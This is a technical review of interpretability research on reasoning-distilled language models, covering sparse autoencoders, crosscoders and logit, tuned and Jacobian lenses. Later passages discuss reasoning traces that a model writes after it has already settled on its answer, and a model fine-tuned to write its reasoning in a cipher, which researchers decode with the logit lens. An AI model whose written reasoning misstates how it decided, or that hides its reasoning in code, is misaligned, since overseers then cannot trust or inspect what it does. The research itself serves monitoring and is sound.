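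Supervised fine-tuning changed which channels were outliers more than GRPO did when both started from the same pretrained model. The number of outliers barely changed, going from 4.19 per cent of channels before fine-tuning on mathematics to 4.36 per cent after. In a separate run that applied GRPO after supervised fine-tuning, the other channels changed more relative to their initial activation than the outliers did.

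A change in the outlier channels could affect the accuracy of a dictionary of the output layer. Suppose a channel has a value of about 20 at every position after the final normalisation, and the dictionary's copy of one token's row is off by 0.05 in that channel. The token's logit is then wrong by 1 at every position. If the channel had been close to zero in the base model, the same row error would have been harmless. This is mainly a risk for dictionaries fitted to the base model, since a dictionary fitted to the student can adapt to the student's outliers through the logit loss. Jha and colleagues measured the last layer before the final normalisation, which rescales the channels, so their results don't show how large the outliers are when they reach the output layer.

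### Lower rank can help or hurt

Training on written reasoning can also reduce the number of directions the hidden states use. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on coding problems with chain-of-thought solutions. They stacked the hidden states from all layers and all reasoning tokens into one matrix and counted how many directions held most of its energy. Energy normally means the sum of the squared singular values.

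| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Directions holding 95% of the energy | 293.3 | 85.3 |
| Directions holding 99% of the energy | 615.2 | 205.5 |
| Energy outside the strongest 64 directions | 27.6% | 7.7% |

The model used only a fraction of its 2,048 dimensions even before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the coding problems rose from 15.5 to 32.5 per cent, which Solgi and colleagues take as a sign that the states became more structured instead of collapsing.

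The link between rank and skill is weaker than it looks. A version fine-tuned on the same dataset without chains of thought scored 41.2 per cent, but the paper does not report its rank. It also does not specify whether both models were given the same reasoning text. If each model was given its own, shorter or more repetitive text could have lowered the count by itself.

Lower rank could make the states easier to decompose. A dictionary for hidden states would have fewer directions to cover, so it could reproduce more of their variation with the same number of active features. A dictionary for the output layer could also benefit, because its errors in reconstructing the rows would matter only along the directions the states still use.

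But if the model kept the same number of features, they would have to overlap more. For *N* directions in *d* dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least (*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1)). With 1,000 features, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.05 in 293 dimensions and 0.10 in 85. More overlap causes more interference and gives an autoencoder more ways to write the same state as a sum of features.

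Lower rank would also make the output dictionary's errors less even. For example, two tokens might have row residuals of length 0.6, one along each axis of a two-dimensional space. If half of the hidden states are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), both tokens have a mean squared logit error of 0.72. If all the states are (2, 0), one token has an error of 1.2 logits at every position, for a mean squared error of 1.44, and the other has none. The average across the two tokens is still 0.72, but if the token with the error often competes for first place, top-1 agreement falls.

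### Features unique to the distilled models

Baek and Tegmark compared DeepSeek's Qwen students of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with their base models to find out what the students had learned, which similarity scores and rank don't show. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes the hidden states of both models as input.

For each token, the crosscoder combines the base model's state a_A and the student's state a_B into a single list of feature activations:

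f = ReLU(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding the base model's state and one for rebuilding the student's. Training penalises both the reconstruction errors and each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions.

The relative length of the two directions shows which model uses the feature. If the student's direction is *r* times as long as the base model's, the normalised relative norm is r / (1 + r). This score is 0.5 when the directions are equally long and 0.75 when the student's is three times as long. A score near 1 means that only the student uses the feature, and a score near 0 means that only the base model does.

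The crosscoders had 32,768 features and used the hidden state halfway through each model. They trained on 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and 200 million tokens of general text. Most features scored close to 0.5, and the number of features fell exponentially towards either end of the scale.

Baek and Tegmark asked GPT-4o-mini to describe the 100 features with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest. The features most specific to the students included one for self-reflection, where the model doubts a step and often writes "wait", and one for checking a calculation. Some of the features most specific to the base model also responded to reasoning text, but steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more. Baek and Tegmark think these features probably just detect the word "wait".

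They then removed features that often fired on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "However", and measured how much those words' logits changed. The logits dropped substantially in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model. However, the choice of features made this contrast more likely. They removed only features with a score above 0.5, which have longer directions in the distilled model, so removing them takes more out of its hidden state than out of the base model's.

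Adding a single feature's direction changed the length of the distilled model's reasoning. With one feature, the model answered "What is 5-1?" using coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and repeatedly checked its result. With another, it found the next number in the sequence 16, 32, 48 in a few short steps, whereas before it had considered several alternative patterns.

The crosscoder for the 14-billion-parameter student had the highest average score, which Baek and Tegmark interpret as a sign that larger students develop more features of their own. The score may also reflect the students' different starting models. DeepSeek started the two smaller students from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the 14-billion-parameter one from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B. The larger student had more mathematics to learn, so some of its unique features may concern mathematics rather than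 reasoning as such.

The penalty can also make the crosscoder show a feature as unique to the student when the base model represents the same concept weakly. Dropping the feature's direction in the base model may then reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

Baek and Tegmark also tested whether distillation made the hidden states more regular. If a model represents the relation between "man" and "woman" in the same way as that between "king" and "queen", the four states form a parallelogram. They measured the deviation from one as

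‖E_a − E_b − E_c + E_d‖ / √(‖E_a‖² + ‖E_b‖² + ‖E_c‖² + ‖E_d‖²)

For the points (1, 0), (1, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), this is zero. Moving the last point to (3, 2) raises it to 1/5 = 0.2.

The comparison between the base and distilled models used pairs of words with many kinds of relation, after reducing the hidden states to 20 dimensions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the word pairs generally formed better parallelograms in the base model, but at 14 billion the distilled model did better on every relation tested. If this regularity carried over to the last layer, distillation might make a large model's states easier to decompose and a small model's harder. However, the measurements come from the middle of the network, and regular word pairs don't guarantee that a small dictionary will fit the states.

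### Can a base model's dictionary be reused?

Training a new sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and the features of separately trained autoencoders don't correspond. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one autoencoder per layer on hidden states from the base model and all its RL checkpoints together. They then froze the autoencoders and measured how each feature's average activation changed during RL.

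In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change over 13 checkpoints occurred in about ten features. The largest shift in average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text.

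Adding the strengthened features' directions to the base model's hidden states reproduced much of the effect of training:

| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Any answer in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base with the directions added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues scored answers regardless of format. Early training therefore mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find. But when they trained it for another 2,000 steps, this format-independent accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

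These results make it plausible that a dictionary trained only on the base model would still work after a short run of reinforcement learning, but they don't test this, because the autoencoder was trained on states from every checkpoint. Those states also came only from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A dictionary could fit them well and still miss features that appear only in the middle of a long solution.

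The crosscoder results are the closest evidence on distillation, and they suggest that a dictionary from the base model would cover most of the student's features but might miss the ones for self-reflection and checking. Even the shared features might not transfer, because a score of 0.5 means only that a feature's vectors in the two models have the same length. The vectors could still point in different directions.

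A direct test is possible because researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of both Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled student, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They could run both models on the same text and measure how much of the variation in each model's states the base model's autoencoder reproduces. A large drop for the student would show that the base model's features no longer describe its states well. Testing whether those states are also harder to decompose would require training a new autoencoder on them with the same recipe. If it fitted the student's states as well as the base model's autoencoder fits the base model's states, the student's states would be different but no harder to decompose.

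### Reasoning, or the words that go with it?

The features that researchers call "reasoning features" may only detect words that are common in reasoning text. The dispute over this centres on R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the model's hidden states at layer 19. It explained 84.2 per cent of their variance with an average of 85 active features. A distilled model's hidden states can therefore be decomposed fairly well, although there is no matching figure for its base model.

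To find reasoning features, they chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses far more often than ordinary written solutions do. Their ReasonScore for feature *i* is

ReasonScore_i = p_i × H_i^0.7 − q_i

Here p_i is the feature's share of all activation near those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and q_i is its share everywhere else. H_i measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds to all ten equally. A feature with 0.20 per cent of the activation near the words and 0.05 per cent elsewhere scores 0.15 per cent if H_i is 1, but only 0.07 per cent if H_i is 0.5. The score therefore penalises a feature that responds to only one of the words, such as "wait".

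Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They report that these features are absent from the base model. They then strengthened promising features one at a time while the model solved problems. At best, scores rose from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 50 to 54 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Answers to MATH-500 became up to 20.5 per cent longer.

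The gain on AIME is four more correct answers out of 30. It is also the best result among several features that had passed a screening on MATH-500, so some of it may be luck.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a reasoning feature should respond to reasoning however it is worded, and not to typical reasoning words in other text. For 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text.

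Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the 100 features came from the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained. Of these, 77 responded on one dataset and 59 on the other, but only 46 and 25, respectively, showed a large effect, meaning a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

They gave as many as 20 of the remaining features from each combination to the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, it wrote ordinary text intended to activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning text to try to keep the feature from activating. None of the 248 features they tested this way met their definition of a reasoning feature.

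The second test is harsh because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so the result shows that each feature can fail but not how often it fails on normal text. The first test has a different weakness. Inserting "Wait, but" into a passage can make it read as if the writer is reconsidering, and a feature for reconsidering could reasonably respond to that.

Ma and colleagues also chose their features differently, so they may not have tested the 46 that Galichin and colleagues identified. Running the same tests on those 46 would address the disagreement directly.

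They offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. They model the hidden state during reasoning as one fixed direction for a cue, such as "wait", plus variation of total strength *b* spread over *m* other directions. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty λ discards any component weaker than λ/2. It keeps the cue, which is strong in one direction, but the variation becomes weaker in each direction as *m* grows. If λ is half of *b*, the autoencoder can recover at most 48 per cent of the variation's energy when *m* is 16, and at most 1.4 per cent when *m* is 100. These limits apply even if the autoencoder's dictionary contains all the right directions.

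The same argument could apply to the changes distillation makes. Cai and colleagues found that the Qwen student's gains depended on many weak directions in its weight update acting together. If the resulting changes in its hidden states are spread as widely, a sparse dictionary would capture the new tendency to write "wait" but miss much of the other change.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, found a further sign that reasoning and its surface form are hard to separate. They trained sparse autoencoders on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and weakened the three features with the highest total activation while the model was thinking. The model's LaTeX formatting and boxed answers got worse each time, and weakening one of the features also made the text longer and more repetitive. They conclude that reasoning and formatting share features. But features chosen for their total activation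 may be general-purpose ones that the model needs for any text.

On balance, the evidence supports Ma and colleagues' interpretation of single features. Steering shows that a feature affects the output, but a feature that only makes "wait" more likely could also lengthen an answer and sometimes improve it. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning being spread over many features.

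The dispute matters less for explaining individual predictions. A feature that favours "wait" helps explain why "wait" had a higher logit than "so", whether or not the feature represents doubt.

### Do distilled models pack their features more densely?

Distillation could make a model harder to decompose by adding features without adding dimensions. No published study appears to have measured superposition density, the number of features per dimension, before and after reasoning training. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how many features a model has.

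The simplest estimate is the number of live features in a sparse autoencoder (those that activate at least once on a large sample of text) divided by the number of dimensions. This depends mostly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Galichin and colleagues gave their autoencoder 16 features per dimension, and He and colleagues used 32 for the same model's output layer. If nearly all the features are live, the estimates will be close to 16 and 32 whatever the model contains. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature, such as one for animals, into narrower ones for dogs, birds and fish, which also count as live. Allowing fewer active features per vector lowers the count, as it did for the Qwen3.5-2B output dictionary.

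*Toy Models of Superposition* has a measure that takes overlap into account. A feature's share of a dimension is its squared length divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself:

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d̂_i is the direction d_i scaled to length 1. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, each feature has a share of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In the pentagon, each of the five features has 2/5. A lower share means denser packing.

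This works in a toy network because the researcher knows the true features, but splitting still distorts the result with a learned dictionary. If the dictionary for the triangle contained two copies of feature a, each copy would have a share of 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4, and the features would seem more densely packed although the network hadn't changed.

A third estimate weights features by use, applying the formula for effective rank to their shares of the total activation. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one has 97 per cent of the activation and the others have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2. Rare features add little, so the estimate should depend less on dictionary size. It would still rise if a larger dictionary split a common feature into several active ones.

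The fall in rank that Solgi and colleagues found doesn't settle the question either. If the number of features stayed the same while the number of directions fell from 293 to 85, the density more than tripled. But the rank may have fallen because the model was using fewer features, in which case the density might not have changed.

Comparing a student with its base could still be informative without a true count of features. A researcher would train autoencoders on both models' hidden states with the same text, sparsity and random seeds, at several dictionary sizes. The estimated counts would grow with the dictionary, but the ratio between student and base might not. If the student had more features per dimension at every size, and needed more active features to reach the same reconstruction quality, that would be good evidence of denser packing. To learn whether the output layer had also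 become denser, the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with dictionaries fitted to that layer's rows.

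## How well lenses read reasoning models

Distillation could make a model's middle layers harder to read even if its final predictions remain easy to rebuild. Researchers read those layers with a lens, which turns an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. The three lenses described here all end by multiplying a vector by the output layer, so a change in either the hidden states or the output layer can alter the list.

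### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The logit lens treats the hidden state after layer ℓ, written h_ℓ, as if it came from the last layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the output layer and norm is the final normalisation. The lens needs no fitting. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the lens's margin between two tokens is a running estimate of the final margin, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

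The estimate is good only if the middle layers already store a concept in the direction the output layer responds to. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to align with the output layer. Earlier layers can use whatever directions suit the computation that follows.

Suppose the toy model's later layers rotate every state 90 degrees clockwise. A middle state of (−1, 2) then reaches the output layer as (2, 1), and the model's top token is "wait". The logit lens multiplies (−1, 2) by the rows without this rotation, which gives "so" a logit of 3 and "wait" a logit of 0.

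The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate map for each layer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) writes its logits as

W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ a vector. Fitting leaves the model alone and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final token probabilities and the lens's. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes this as a kind of distillation, with the model's last layer as the teacher. In the toy model, A_ℓ would learn the quarter-turn. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each layer's matrix has about 16.8 million entries to learn.

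The Jacobian lens replaces the learned matrix with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here gives the change in each entry of the final hidden state for a small change in each entry of the middle one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They average the slopes over many positions and texts:

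J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average is over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text and, within each prompt, over every position t and every position t′ at or after t. Because the average includes later positions, a token can rank high when the model is disposed to write it at some point, even if it won't come next. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

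The Jacobian lens uses only a slope, so it leaves out any constant part of the prediction. If one entry of the final state equals 10 + 2x, where x is an entry of the middle state, a tuned lens can learn both the 10 and the 2, but the Jacobian lens keeps only the 2. If the 10 decides the next token, the Jacobian lens will miss that token, even though it correctly shows what the middle state contributes.

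The averaging also biases the lens towards certain directions. In tests on open models, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the lens picks out those whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A direction that matters only in an unusual context could therefore get a low score.

The logit lens needs the middle states to line up with the output layer's rows. A tuned lens learns its map through one output layer, so it would need refitting if training changed that layer. J_ℓ only maps a state to the last layer, so a researcher can decode the result with any compatible checkpoint's output layer.

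### What a lens should agree with

A lens's fidelity can mean its agreement with the model's final prediction, with another method's reading of the same state, or with the effect of changing the state. A lens can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Agreement with the final prediction is the easiest to measure, but it can lower a lens's score for showing intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and the next piece of the copied sentence in the last layers. A lens that matched the final prediction at every layer would have shown none of the arithmetic. They report that the tuned lens tends to show the output early in this way, and consider it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

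The logit and tuned lenses both use the output layer, so a faulty row in that layer can distort both readings and make them agree on a wrong answer. A linear probe, a small classifier trained directly on hidden states, is a more independent check because it doesn't use the output layer.

Researchers can test a lens causally by changing the hidden state along the direction that the lens links to a token, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the hidden states, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

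They then split the model's own representation of each concept into a combination of 16 lens directions, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. With changes of equal size, swapping the lens part worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds what the model can put into words. The results also mean that the lens misses most of what a hidden state contains.

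### The failed replication on GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues say their lens recovers meaningful content at depths where the logit lens does not, though they found readings from roughly the first third of the network noisy. An independent re-implementation on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and medium, did not show this advantage. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two lenses nearly tied at the remaining layer.

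The first fit of the Jacobian lens used only 30 text sequences, but fitting on 150 barely changed the result. Skipping early positions mattered more. In the small model's early layers, the average rank improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped, though the logit lens still did much better. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code skips the first 16 positions of each text because their statistics are atypical. A replication that included them would make the Jacobian lens look worse than it should.

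Ranking the next token is a poor test of a lens built from slopes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how the current state influences outputs. In the GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. That result is harder to dismiss because the task is closer to the lens's purpose. But it isn't decisive either, because a disposition to mention a concept is not a prediction of the exact word at a given position.

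Testing on GPT-2 also favours the logit lens, which did reasonably well on that model in the original tuned-lens work but failed on two other model families, BLOOM and OPT. A fairer replication would use prompts with a known intermediate step, check which lens detects it, and then swap that step for another. Until someone does this across model sizes, the GPT-2 result is a reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens is better on small models. It provides little evidence about reasoning models with 7 billion parameters or more.

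### Does the model settle on an answer before writing it?

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive lens test on distilled reasoning models. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning shows when it reaches its answer. They tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same sizes, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The seven sets of problems covered mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science.

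Li and colleagues divided each trace into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each one. They counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The lens result matched the text on 61.9 per cent of steps on average.

They classify 58.0 per cent of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter student gave the answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps. Their main conclusion is that a written trace can improve accuracy and still be a poor guide to when the model formed its answer.

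The 58 per cent figure probably overstates how often this happens. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and the text disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. Because the rule doesn't require that probability to be high, it also covers steps where the text has already given the answer and the lens fails to find it. About 85 per cent of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not find the answer at least two steps before the text gave it. For Gemma-3-27B, which caps its logits and so compresses the lens's probabilities, all 5,880 mismatches fell into this category.

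The evidence is better for a smaller set of 314 traces that Li and colleagues examined more closely. In these, the committed answer never changed during the confabulated steps, and its average probability was 0.85. Replacing the text of steps classified only as confabulated changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so the models didn't need that text. However, steps written after the answer has appeared in the trace would give the same result.

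In a different test, models settled on correct answers late. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) interrupted Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and two earlier checkpoints during addition problems and asked for an immediate answer. Halfway through, at most 18.8 per cent of traces in any condition had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later interruption. By 80 per cent of the way through, at most 44.4 per cent had. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute Li and colleagues, but a model may not stick to an answer that a lens can find early.

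### Checking the logit lens against Patchscopes

Li and colleagues checked their lens readings in several ways, including with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and uses the model to turn its content into words. On 8,864 steps from three models, the lens and Patchscopes agreed on whether the correct answer was present in 75.6 per cent of steps at middle depth and 74.7 per cent at the final layer. In every disagreement at middle depth, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens didn't. At the final layer, the lens alone detected it on 1.5 per cent of steps.

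They conclude that the logit lens is conservative, because it rarely finds an answer that Patchscopes misses. But the middle-depth figures would show the same pattern if the lens never found the answer. It would then find nothing that Patchscopes missed, and the two methods would agree wherever Patchscopes also found nothing. This may be close to what happened, since in Llama-3.1-8B more than 80 per cent of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13 per cent of layers. The share of steps on which both methods found the answer would settle this, but the published figures don't include it.

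At the final layer the logit lens reproduces the model's next-token probabilities, so its disagreements with Patchscopes there can't be lens errors in the usual sense. They show that Patchscopes can find an answer that the model holds but isn't about to write. Li and colleagues also argue that their 61.9 per cent is a lower bound on how well the traces match the models' internal commitment, but this doesn't follow, because the true match is lower than the measured one if the lens misses an answer before the text gives it.

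A comparison with a tuned lens is more relevant to distillation because it includes one of the two students. On MATH-500, the tuned and logit lenses agreed about commitment in 99.4 per cent of cases for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 99.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By this measure, the distilled model's logit-lens readings needed no more correction than the other model's. But each tuned lens was trained on only 30 problems, too few to determine a map with about 12.8 million entries per layer. The tuned lenses may have agreed with the logit lens only because training had barely moved them from their starting point.

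The causal check removed the direction of the answer's output row from the hidden state and recorded how often the final answer switched between right and wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the ranges over four depths were:

| Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7–23% | 5–12% |
| ProsQA (planning) | 5–8% | 25–38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0–7% | 0–5% |

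The answer direction mattered more in the distilled model for planning and somewhat less for mathematics. These effects may be overestimated, because Li and colleagues subtracted up to ten times the component they wanted to remove and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. After this subtraction, the 32-billion-parameter student sometimes produced only repeated fragments of the answer. Subtracting random directions at the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the model.

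The overall scores also don't show that distillation makes the lens less reliable. The match between lens and text was 72.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 71.9 per cent for its distilled counterpart. At 14 billion parameters the distilled model was 5.6 points higher, and at 32 billion it was 10.6 points lower. Without one general-knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, that last gap shrinks to 1.2 points. On that test, four of the nine models scored about 90 per cent and the other five scored 25 per cent or less, with no clear pattern by family or training. This split may reflect how the models format their answers more than when they reach them.

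These pairs also can't isolate distillation. The Instruct models had their own post-training, and DeepSeek started the 7-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Reading reasoning written in a cipher

A lens can be useful because its reading differs from the model's output. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, studied a version of R1-Distill-Llama-70B that writes its reasoning in a simple letter-substitution cipher and its answers in plain English. They tested whether the logit lens could recover the English reasoning from the hidden states without knowledge of the cipher.

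Each of the 50 test questions required two intermediate facts. One asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. For each enciphered word, Fang and Marks measured how often the lens's top token was the English word the model was in the middle of writing. The two matched most often in the middle-to-late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80.

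To recover whole traces, they took the lens's top token at every position, dropped repeats, and had a small language model turn the list into readable English. A larger model then graded the result against the true reasoning. Traces from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but keeping only the lens's high-confidence tokens improved the scores considerably.

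The result shows that a distilled model's middle layers can remain readable through the ordinary output layer, even when the model's text isn't readable. But this was a favourable case, because the fine-tuning left the output layer unchanged and the enciphered traces were direct translations of English ones. Fang and Marks warn that a code which emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as directly. They also didn't run the same test on a version of Llama without distillation, so the result doesn't show whether distillation made the states easier or harder to read.

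### The fitting text changes the reading

The tuned and Jacobian lenses bring in a further influence, the text used to fit them. He and colleagues call this corpus conditionality. They fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on 100 English or 100 Chinese web texts, then applied them to identical hidden states from 80 prompts. To measure the effect of chance, they fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens:

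| Layer | English and Chinese, two pairs | Two English lenses | Two Chinese lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100%, 100% | 8% | 10% |
| 26 | 85%, 85% | 1% | 6% |
| 28 | 66%, 70% | 1% | 2% |
| 31 | 64%, 65% | 4% | 5% |

On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, and fitting them on 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87 per cent. The English and Chinese versions of a simpler method related to the tuned lens disagreed on up to 94 per cent.

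In many of the disagreements, the two lenses give translations of the same word. When a Chinese prompt asked for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. Such pairs are often a sign that the same output-layer feature dominates both scores. The readings can therefore match on the concept but differ on the language in which the model represents it.

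The effect arises because J_ℓ is an average over the fitting text. Suppose the toy model's later layers leave a state unchanged in some contexts and swap its two entries in others. If 60 per cent of the fitting text is of the first kind, J_ℓ turns the state (2, 1) into (1.6, 1.4), and "wait" leads "so" by 4.6 to 4.4. If the share is 40 per cent, the same model and state give (1.4, 1.6), and "so" leads by the same amount.

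No published test appears to compare a lens fitted on web text with one fitted on reasoning traces, so the consequences for reasoning models have to be inferred. Long traces contain many positions where a model checks a result or changes course. Web text contains few, so a lens fitted on it would give those positions little weight and might show "but" where a lens fitted on traces showed "wait". If both texts are in English, the shift should be smaller than the one between English and Chinese. The figures of 1 to 8 per cent for the two English lenses do not indicate its size, because those lenses were fitted on the same kind of text.

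Text length is probably a smaller concern. He and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens for Ministral, far shorter than the traces used to train DeepSeek's student models. But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the Jacobian's strength lies in links between nearby positions and in a few special positions, so distant text may add little to the average.

Researchers already apply lenses to text unlike the text they were fitted on. *REVEAL* (2026), which studies the hidden states of AI agents during tasks, uses ready-made Jacobian lenses without refitting them on the agents' traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a possible remedy, the J++-lens, which sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. This could reduce the influence of unhelpful positions, but it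 can't add kinds of positions that are missing from the fitting text.

A researcher could test the inference with fairly little compute by fitting two lenses on web text and two on the model's own traces, then comparing their top tokens on the same hidden states. For Qwen3.5-9B, fitting one lens on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on a single graphics card.

### Lenses before and after post-training

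No published study appears to measure lens fidelity in both a reasoning-distilled model and its base model. The closest is Dalton's study, which followed Olmo-3-7B from its base checkpoint through supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and RLVR. All the checkpoints have the same architecture and vocabulary.

Dalton took a Jacobian lens fitted on the base model and applied it to hidden states from layer 23 of the later checkpoints, at 30 places in written addition problems where the model used a carried digit. Each transported state was decoded twice, once with the checkpoint's own final normalisation and output layer and once with the base model's. The table shows the median rank of the correct next token, where 1 is best:

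| Checkpoint | Before the carried digit, own output layer | Before the carried digit, base's | Before the result, own output layer | Before the result, base's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| After RLVR | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the carried digit, the lens was nearly useless with the trained models' own output layers but almost perfect with the base model's. Just before the result, the choice of output layer made little difference. The hidden states therefore still contained the information in a form that the base model's output layer could decode. Linear probes support this, since they recovered carried digits about equally well after fine-tuning and after RLVR.

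The size of the mismatch is surprising, because DPO and reinforcement learning usually change a model's weights very little. The mismatch may be this large because the transported states are unlike real final hidden states. If they are large in a direction that real states rarely use, a small change to the output rows along that direction would barely affect the model's predictions but could ruin the lens reading. Dalton changed the final normalisation and the output layer together, so the test can't show which caused the mismatch. Dalton also used places chosen for their strong influence on later reasoning, which may not be typical.

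A researcher could mistake a lens mismatch for a change in what the model represents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on an original model, applied it to later versions, and counted words related to falsity in the readings. For a version trained with reinforcement learning, the readings contained few such words when the prompt included false statements. The model may have treated the statements as true, or the lens may have matched it poorly. The study partly guards against the second possibility, because a version fine-tuned on documents about one false fact still gave falsity-related readings for other false facts. This shows that the lens still worked after fine-tuning, but not that it still worked after reinforcement learning.

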